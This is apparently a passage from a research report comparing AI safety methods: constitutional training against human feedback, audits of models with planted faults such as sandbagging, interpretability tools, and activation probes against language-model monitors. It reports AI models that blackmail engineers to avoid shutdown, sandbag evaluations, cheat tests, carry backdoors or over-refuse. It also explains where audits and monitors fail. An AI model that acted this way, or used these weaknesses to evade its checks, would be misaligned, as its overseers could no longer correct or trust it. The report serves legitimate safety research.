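That removes one bias, but others can remain. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the AI's label as a proxy for the probability that a human would prefer one reply to the other. Suppose 55 percent of people would prefer reply A to reply B, but the feedback model is biased against A's informal language and estimates 40 percent. A million more of its labels would reduce random error, but the preference model would still learn to rank A below B.

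The 2022 version of constitutional training replaced human labels with AI labels only for harm. The assistant that wrote and revised the first-stage answers had also learned to be helpful from human feedback, so human preferences shaped the constitutional models at several points.

### The 2022 experiment

Bai and colleagues compared several models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. One was trained on human labels for helpfulness alone, and another on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers also tested a model that had completed only the first constitutional stage, which trains on revised answers.

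Crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation and, at every turn, chose between replies from two models. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 snapshots of the models at different points in training. The researchers converted these choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 100-point lead means that crowdworkers prefer a model about 64 percent of the time.

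The constitutional models scored higher on harmlessness than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Letting the feedback model reason before labelling made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. For a second measure, a program predicted how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4. On 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 replies to each, the constitutional models and the model trained on both kinds of human label all became less harmful by this measure during training.

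The harmlessness result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two groups of models differed in other ways. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project that asked workers only to choose the more harmless reply. Those workers often chose evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparison, the researchers told the judges to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one, if both were equally harmless. They therefore judged the human-feedback model by a standard it hadn't been trained on, whereas they had trained the constitutional models on principles written with that standard in mind. Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the human-feedback model's score, and its harmlessness rating did fall late in training.

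The constitutional models also went through an extra stage of training on revised answers before reinforcement learning, while the human-feedback models started it from a plain pretrained model. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would have had to collect new human labels under the new instructions and train both models from the same starting point.

The experiment supports a claim about two whole procedures. A developer could replace the old harmlessness labels with a short list of principles and get a model that crowdworkers preferred by the standard the developer now cared about. The experiment gives no evidence about replacing human labels for helpfulness, because every preference-trained model in the study was trained with them.

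### Changing only the labels

Lee and colleagues point out that the 2022 study had not directly compared human and AI feedback, and designed an experiment to do so. They took pairs of replies that people had already labelled and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They then trained one preference model on each set of labels and used each preference model to train a small assistant. The AI labels replaced all the human preference labels, including those for helpfulness, while most of the procedure stayed the same.

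The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and holding a harmless one. For the first two, human raters ranked replies without knowing a correct answer, and the researchers counted how often raters preferred each trained assistant to a baseline without reinforcement learning. For the third, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful. Raters tend to prefer longer replies, so the researchers also estimated what the results would have been if all replies had been the same length.

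| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels, adjusted for length | Human labels, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

The baseline's harmless rate was 64 percent. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the assistant trained on AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful conversation, or 47 and 50 percent after adjusting for length. The unadjusted differences on these two tasks were not statistically significant, but the 12-point lead in harmlessness was.

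The study also shows why a developer should compare finished models and not just labels. On pairs of replies held back from training, preference models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. Their accuracy was 79.3 percent versus 74.2 percent for summaries, and 76.0 percent versus 67.8 percent for helpful conversation. Yet the assistants trained with the two kinds of preference model did about equally well. In another test, the less accurate of two preference models for summaries produced the better assistant.

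### Would "on par" pass a non-inferiority test?

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can perform "on-par" with human feedback, and the 2026 statistical review still cites the study for that finding. For summaries and helpful conversation, the researchers base this conclusion on finding no significant difference. They set no margin, so they did not test for non-inferiority.

Their data could have supported such a test, because the baseline works like the unprotected model in a three-arm safeguard experiment. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on human labels to the baseline, so the test could detect the effect of training. This gives the study better assay sensitivity than most comparisons of safety techniques.

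Whether the AI-labelled assistant would have passed depends on the margin and the number of comparisons. The researchers used about 2,000 sets of replies, with three raters for each, but these covered several tasks and models. Suppose each result for summaries came from 500 independent comparisons. The 50 percent win rate in the direct comparison would then have a 95 percent interval from about 45.6 to 54.4 percent. If the developer had accepted any win rate above 45 percent, the new technique would just pass. With the length-adjusted win rate of 47 percent, the lower end would drop to 42.6 percent and the technique would fail. It would still fail if the three raters' votes were counted as 1,500 independent comparisons, because the lower end would rise only to 44.5 percent.

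The results are similar when the margin is based on the standard technique's effect. Human feedback's 73 percent win rate over the baseline is 23 points better than an even split. If the new technique has to keep half of that advantage, the margin is 11.5 points. With 500 independent comparisons per assistant, the upper end of the interval for the loss is about 7.6 points, so the new technique passes. After the adjustment for length, human feedback's advantage is only 11 points and the margin shrinks to 5.5. The upper end is now about 8.1 points, so the same technique fails. About half of the apparent benefit of human feedback on this task came from longer summaries, so a margin based on the unadjusted figure would have been about twice as large as it should be.

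The harmlessness result doesn't need a margin because it shows a significant improvement. But Lee and colleagues took their human harmlessness labels from the data Anthropic published with its earlier project, and Bai and colleagues blamed that project's labels for rewarding evasion. The two experiments therefore aren't independent evidence that AI labels beat human ones on harmlessness, and both may show mainly that those human labels were poor.

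### Written specifications and unfamiliar situations

Both early experiments tested conversation. By 2025, developers were also using models as agents that read files, send emails and take other actions with little supervision. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it was not enough for the fictional traps described earlier, in which models had tools and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

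The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations. This lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Choosing the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's human-feedback training worked even worse, and the researchers think its scores were a poor measure of conduct in these situations. When they used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

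They also trained models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the documents did not target blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have found similar gains on open models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a written specification, then on short conversations that complied with it. The rate of misconduct when acting as an agent fell from 68 to 5 percent for one model and from 54 to 7 percent for another. A comparison method, which trained only on conversations that included written reasoning about the specification, reached 48 and 14 percent. But the advantage depended on the amount of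 data. With up to 80,000 training conversations, the comparison method caught up on the second model, and both methods brought the rate close to zero.

In one of their smaller experiments, they gave two copies of a model different specifications. The first explained a taste for certain cheeses by their low price, and the second by their link with America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. If they had tested the copies only on questions about cheese, they might have judged the two equivalent.

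OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported less encouraging results. One model read about 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved well, a second read the same number in which they behaved badly, and a third read neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, they ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chats, the first two models scored about the same. When they worked as agents, the three models did not differ significantly.

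In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The model learned the rules well enough to choose the listed cheeses and American companies almost every time. It also gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. But when acting as an agent, it took harmful actions no less often than before, and somewhat more often with two of the three constitutions.

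Differences between these studies may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and the temptation to protect one's goals, the same motives their agent tests bring out. The five rules in the November study were more general, and OpenAI's documents were stories that did not explain a specification. OpenAI also left out safety training after the documents, so it did not test whether the two work better together. Documents probably help with unfamiliar situations when they explain the relevant motives and the developer follows them with good examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted Li and colleagues' method for Gemini 3 Flash, found the example conversations effective at instilling traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

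The studies also differ on whether a constitution should give reasons. Li and colleagues found that one model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harmful actions 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules, and 2 percent with explanations. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with and without reasons, but their explanations were unusual because they used loyalty to America as the basis for rules such as avoiding harm.

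Later training can undo some of the effects of training on a constitution. Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded their models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests and the constitutional models to 60 percent. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The constitutional models had also learned to justify their harmful answers. In 92 percent of those answers, their reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. A comparison made before this training would have missed both the lost advantage and the justifications.

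These 2026 experiments show that some ways of teaching a specification work better than others, and that ordinary chat data left a gap in Claude's behaviour. None of them trained a comparison model on new human preference labels, so they don't show how a specification compares with equally careful human feedback, collected on agent tasks from people who had time to think.

Laboratories now combine the methods. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic uses documents about the constitution, carefully written example conversations and many kinds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its public specification as a target for training and evaluation, and says that no single method can teach everything in it. A developer who claims to match "human feedback" therefore has to say whether the comparison is with crowdworkers' labels from 2022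 or with one of these mixtures, which would be much harder to match.

### From equal ratings to equal safety

These experiments show that constitutional training is at least as safe as human feedback only if their measures track safety. Two of the three tasks in the Google study barely measure it. We learn almost nothing about whether a model would help with a crime from a rater's preference between two summaries of a Reddit post. Even on the harmlessness task, raters saw single replies in conversation, while the blackmail tests revealed faults that appear only when a model has tools and something to lose.

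Agent tests are closer to the risks that matter, but good scores on them can go out of date. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A new training method that matched the old one on blackmail tests could still be worse at preventing these failures.

Refusals are another problem, because a harmless rate counts every refusal as a success. Suppose the model trained on human labels answers 80 percent of prompts and the one trained on AI labels answers 40 percent, and 30 percent of each model's answers are harmful. Their harmless rates would be 76 and 88 percent, the same as in the Google study, but the second model would be no better at avoiding harm when it answers. These shares are invented, but they are consistent with the reported harmless rates. Bai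 and colleagues handled this better in the 2022 experiment by measuring the same models' helpfulness and telling judges to mark down evasion. They still found that too much training made their models overly harsh, or led them to add stock phrases of reassurance to most replies.

A judge that resembles the labeller can also favour the new technique. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), not to be confused with the statistical review of the same name, notes that the tools that made AI preference labels cheap also made large-scale model evaluation possible. If a feedback model rates confident-sounding answers as more honest, an assistant trained on its labels will learn to sound confident, and a similar model acting as judge will reward it for that. One strength of both early experiments is that human raters made the final comparisons. But Lee and colleagues used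 a language model to help choose which version of each assistant the raters would see, and this could have given a small advantage to the assistant trained on AI labels.

Human labelling also has a benefit that these experiments don't score. People who label thousands of replies see how the model behaves and may notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly observed. A developer who replaces human labels may therefore still need to pay people to read the model's output.

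Finally, a comparison can't reveal faults that both methods share. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven general ways a training method could fail and judges human feedback vulnerable to five of them. For example, a model might pretend to share its developers' goals during training, or behave well in training and differently elsewhere. The paper judges AI feedback vulnerable to the same five and to a sixth, in which the model giving feedback colludes with the model being trained. The argument is theoretical and its conclusions are tentative, but if it is right, models trained by either method could pass the same tests and fail in the same circumstances. A correct finding that the methods are equivalent would therefore not show that either is safe.

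Both methods also share the weakness of relying on people's judgements, because people write and approve the principles used in constitutional training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that someone who agrees that AI should "respect autonomy" may have no settled view on what that requires, and that support for a principle may depend on its wording. It suggests testing whether people equally endorse two principles that mean the same thing, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

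## Interpretability and red-teaming on models with planted faults

Researchers can compare constitutional training with human feedback by looking at how the two resulting models behave. Interpretability checks and red-teaming are harder to compare because they produce evidence about a model, and with an ordinary model nobody knows which evidence is right. If a red team finds nothing and an interpretability tool points to a hidden bias, the tool may have caught a real fault or raised a false alarm.

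Researchers avoid this problem by training a known fault into a model. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. One investigator can read activations and another can question the model, and the researchers can check both their answers against the known fault. These experiments also measure how often a procedure finds a fault that is present, a rate that Kaur says laboratories almost never report for red-teaming.

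### The AuditBench experiment

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that describe a fictional model with that behaviour. For each behaviour and training method, they made two versions, one more resistant than the other to direct questions about the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

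The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent. In the default configuration, it could only chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Each of 12 other configurations added one tool. At the end of a run, the agent listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a separate model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and configuration, for a total of 11,648.

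The default agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools also worked only through the model's inputs and outputs. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the first words of its reply. These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to write their inputs itself, but success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent when another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

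Interpretability tools did less well, and how much they helped depended on the kind of model. The table shows the average effect of five such tools: two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which translates activations from partway through the model into words.

| How the researchers planted the fault | Resistance to questions | Average effect of adding an interpretability tool |
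|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Little change, at about 34 percent |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

On the models in the last row, 9 of the 12 tools scored below the default agent, and no tool beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer would probably consider an interpretability tool a useful addition to questioning after testing it only on the models in the first row, but a hindrance after testing it only on those in the last row.

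The results for single faults vary even more. One fault was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one model with this fault, the default agent found it in 1 of 16 runs. The agent found it in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another fault was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No interpretability tool helped the agent find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

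These success rates don't show how often each method would lead an investigator to report a fault in a model that has none. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the scoring doesn't penalize an agent for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. An interpretability check that replaced red-teaming would have to do well at both finding faults and avoiding false alarms.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

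Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when their output was scored directly, but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents neglecting their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Tools can also distract agents. Those that read summaries from Petri, the program that holds probing conversations with a model, questioned the target roughly a third as often as the default agent did. In half of these runs, the agent's questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised.

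In other cases agents saw the right evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming-competition problems, which was a strong hint, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

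So an AuditBench score measures a tool and an investigator together. A developer who wants to replace red-teaming with an interpretability check should test the check with the people or agents who will use it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. If so, some of the weaker results for interpretability tools would become outdated.

### Similar averages, different catches

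The Petri results mentioned earlier are the clearest warning against comparing techniques by their average. Adding the summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate by 4.6 points. If all the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the loss would go from about 0.2 to 9 points, so Petri would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points. (Runs on the same model are not independent, so the true interval may be wider.)

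But the two configurations caught different faults. The agent with Petri succeeded in 24 more runs than the default agent on models that defer to users who are wrong, and in 23 fewer on models that withhold information to protect animals. If AuditBench had contained only these two behaviours, the default agent would have scored 60 percent and the agent with Petri 61 percent, and a developer could easily have called them equivalent.

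Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri complements ordinary questioning on faults that emerge over several messages. They used Petri's 106 standard scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and don't cover every kind of fault. Replacing ordinary questioning with Petri would therefore improve detection of some faults and worsen detection of others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each fault does. A success rate that counts all 14 behaviours equally doesn't measure this, so the comparison also needs a common scale of harm.

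### A blinded search for sandbagging

AuditBench doesn't test whether investigators can recognise a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with human investigators. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

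A red team of three or four people built five models and chose the tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability, or "sandbagged", unless the prompt contained a password, which the red team could use to prove what the models were able to do. Cedar sandbagged on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. A blue team then had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had made any of them. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90 percent to each sandbagger and at most 50 percent to each of the other models, with evidence that a referee could follow.

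In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three sound models and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit to deploy. One of the sound models, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but still put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 percent. Because the extra layers made Yew larger, the team expected it to do better than the reference and took its ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

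Each family of methods failed in its own way:

- **Reading transcripts** produced many false alarms. An automated analyst thought it suspicious that one sound model had scored 49.9 percent, because this was so close to half. It found nothing wrong with Cedar, whose deliberate mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a smaller model.
- **Prompting** was meant to reveal hidden ability by raising a sandbagger's score. But many prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised the scores of sound models just as much.
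- **Deception probes**, small classifiers that read activations, gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. They were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Double negatives also set them off in a sound model, and they did not work on Oak.
- **Training** was available only in the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours. The blue team trained models on a single correct solution and looked for a jump in their scores. This exposed Cedar, but one sound model also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions and stayed under suspicion.

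The blue team got two of its five classifications right. It ran out of time before it could try training on Oak's puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the team. They also tried sparse autoencoders after the game and found some suspicious features in both sandbaggers. But the strongest feature in the unaltered Llama model concerned refusing an unethical request, which could have looked just as suspicious.

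Probes did better than questioning on Cedar, the reverse of the general pattern in AuditBench. This makes sense if the best method depends on how much a model's output reveals about its fault. Many of the AuditBench faults show up when someone finds the right prompt, while Cedar's answers contained very little for a reader to notice.

Taylor and colleagues say their game gives no quantitative guarantees. It tested one blue team on ten models, five of them in an easier practice round. They couldn't repeat it with the same people, who would already know the answers. The five models in the final game weren't a random sample, since the red team designed them to be hard. Even if they had been, two correct answers out of five would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method catches at least 90 percent of faulty models,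 investigators would have to catch 29 in a row. Taylor and colleagues value such games for revealing how methods fail. Automated investigators can repeat an audit thousands of times, as in AuditBench, but Taylor and colleagues still considered humans better at finding faults.

### When asking the model is enough

An interpretability tool adds little if a model will describe its own fault. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this by controlling what models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed attributes. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently named the wrong attributes. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict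 the rest.

When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability method. When they were missing or false, methods that estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a model's computation, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think the successful methods track what drives the decision, while the others mostly reflect which attributes and values are in the input.

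They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help the best possible investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds to what the investigator already knows about the model's decision from the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. If a tool only repeats what the model would have said when asked, I is zero and so is the gain. A fair test of an interpretability tool therefore needs to compare it with a competent attempt at asking the model. The test should also include models whose explanations are false, because developers most want an alternative to asking for those models.

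### Sparse autoencoder probes against simple baselines

Investigators in these experiments had to find out what was wrong, but sometimes a developer already knows what to look for and only needs a reliable detector, such as a probe that recognises harmful requests in a deployed product. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary probe learns directly from a model's activations, while a sparse autoencoder probe learns from the features that the autoencoder extracts from them. If those features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when training examples are scarce or unreliable.

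The researchers collected 113 datasets, each based on a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested the probes under ordinary conditions and four difficult ones: few examples, very uneven numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training ones. For most of these tests, they imagined a practitioner who uses whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set. They then added sparse autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options and checked whether results on fresh data improved.

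On average, they did not improve in either ordinary or difficult conditions. One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms almost perfectly. It scored 0.99 on English text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the examples into French.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of each text, sparse autoencoder probes won on 2.2 percent of the datasets. When the sparse autoencoder probes could combine information from the whole text and the ordinary probes couldn't, the sparse autoencoder probes won on 19.6 percent of the 60 datasets in that test. That figure fell to 8.7 percent when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too. More than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak version of the standard technique. The same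 thing can happen in any test of a replacement if the developer puts far more work into the new technique than into the old one.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025), however, found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat ordinary ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues considered why in their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They accept that the work by Kantamneni and colleagues shows that the choice of baseline matters. But the Gallifant and Kantamneni studies both tried combining information across a text, so that technique alone can't explain why their results differ. Finding the cause would require matching the models, data, choice of features and type of classifier.

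Lamsiyah and colleagues advise investigators with a known target to start with a well-tuned ordinary probe. They think a sparse autoencoder is more worthwhile when investigators need reusable features for exploring many questions, including ones they haven't thought of yet. The AuditBench model that was sceptical of regulation fits this advice, though sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on AuditBench overall. Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about their own result, calling it one rigorous data point and noting that probing performance measures the usefulness of sparse autoencoders only indirectly.

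### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted fault may be much easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make their faults easier to find. Taylor and colleagues think their models' sandbagging could be either easier or harder to detect than the real thing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the investigators.

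Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk only from another model's replies.

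An activation oracle led an investigator to the quirk in 41.1 percent of cases for the directly trained models, 16.3 percent for comparable students, and 5.6 percent for students of models trained by one particular method. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, tool and base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested this way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Many of the better results came from comparing the model with a version from before it had the quirk, which an auditor of a leading commercial model may not have.

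This suggests that the usual ways of planting faults make interpretability look better than it is. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the training data's unnatural style leaves a mark on the model that a student model doesn't inherit. They used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the size of the effect could differ for serious faults in large models.

Zhong and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that planted rules are a simplified and favourable setting, so a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real audit. On this view, tests on planted faults can rule out a technique even if they can't establish that it works.

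However, that reply assumes the setting is favourable, and planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make the fault harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from the experiment by Zhong and colleagues with a gentler method. The originals had lost about 14 percent of their chat quality, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the starting model's. Retraining repaired much of this. The logit lens, one of the tools that had seemed useless, improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most, so some of its failures may have come from damaged test models.

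Wang and colleagues then built their own models with biases that a medical system could plausibly pick up, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Across 163 models, three interpretability tools each helped an investigator find the racial bias, but steering made the investigator worse at finding an age bias. The effect of damage was also inconsistent. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, so we can't simply use them to correct old results for the damage.

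Building these models can also introduce faults by accident. In an early version of AuditBench, some models added made-up user messages to the end of their replies. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. An investigator who noticed the made-up messages would have learned that something was wrong with the model without learning anything about the planted fault.

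A more direct reply is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and changed the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30 did. The investigator read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would alter the behaviour. The researchers could check the prediction by running the new prompt.

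Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words had all helped investigators find planted faults, but none of them improved these predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for investigator models from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than the investigator in AuditBench, try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but it failed. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

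This is strong evidence that success on planted faults doesn't automatically carry over to natural behaviour, though the task was also different. The investigator was given the odd behaviour and had to explain it, while an auditor has to discover a fault. The researchers also excluded steering and other tools that intervene in the model, because using them could have come close to running the experiment itself.

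For a developer who wants to replace red-teaming with an interpretability check, the best available test would use many planted faults and several methods of planting them, with each fault equally strong in every version, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. It would also include models without planted faults, to measure false alarms, and give separate results for each fault. Natural behaviour is a useful second test when researchers can check its cause by experiment. But it can't show how many faults both techniques missed, because no one has a complete list of a model's natural faults.

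## Activation probes and language-model monitors in use

A developer who screens live conversations for misuse can say in advance which requests it wants to catch, unlike an auditor searching for a planted fault. Leading developers often use a second language model to read conversations and flag the suspicious ones. Researchers now propose activation probes as an alternative that needs far less compute. This proposal is the closest AI safety comes to an ordinary replacement claim, because both techniques examine the same conversations and give the same kind of answer. Researchers can therefore score them on the same labelled examples.

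### Why probes cost so little

A language-model monitor is a complete model that the developer either tells what to look for or fine-tunes on labelled conversations. It processes the whole conversation from scratch and returns a verdict or a probability of harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of a service. Smaller monitors are cheaper, but Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which block requests and replies about subjects such as chemical weapons, still added 23.7 percent to the computation, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

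A probe avoids most of this work because the main model has already turned the conversation into activations in order to reply. For each token, the simplest kind of probe calculates:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran a stress test with 1,000 small classifiers at once, each built on a few sparse autoencoder features, and the main model kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed.

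Only someone who runs the main model can make this saving, because nobody else has its activations. A probe also works with just one model, so the developer has to train a new probe and repeat the comparison for each new model it releases. A language-model monitor can read any model's conversations.

### Matching larger monitors on average

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than misuse because it includes honest requests for medical advice.

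The researchers created training data by having OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and write messages about each one in various tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples that were ambiguous or that a simple program could classify from words such as "trivial". They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included medical records, conversations about mental health, and requests to an assistant with tools. Half of the examples in each test set were high-stakes. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so a probe could score well partly by learning what GPT-4o labels high-stakes. However, people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

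The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They beat monitors built on 1-billion-parameter models, prompted and fine-tuned monitors built on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fine-tuned version of that Llama and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the monitors they matched.

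Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test settings improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so this result doesn't show that probes learn more from such examples than those models do.

### Ten thousand false alarms

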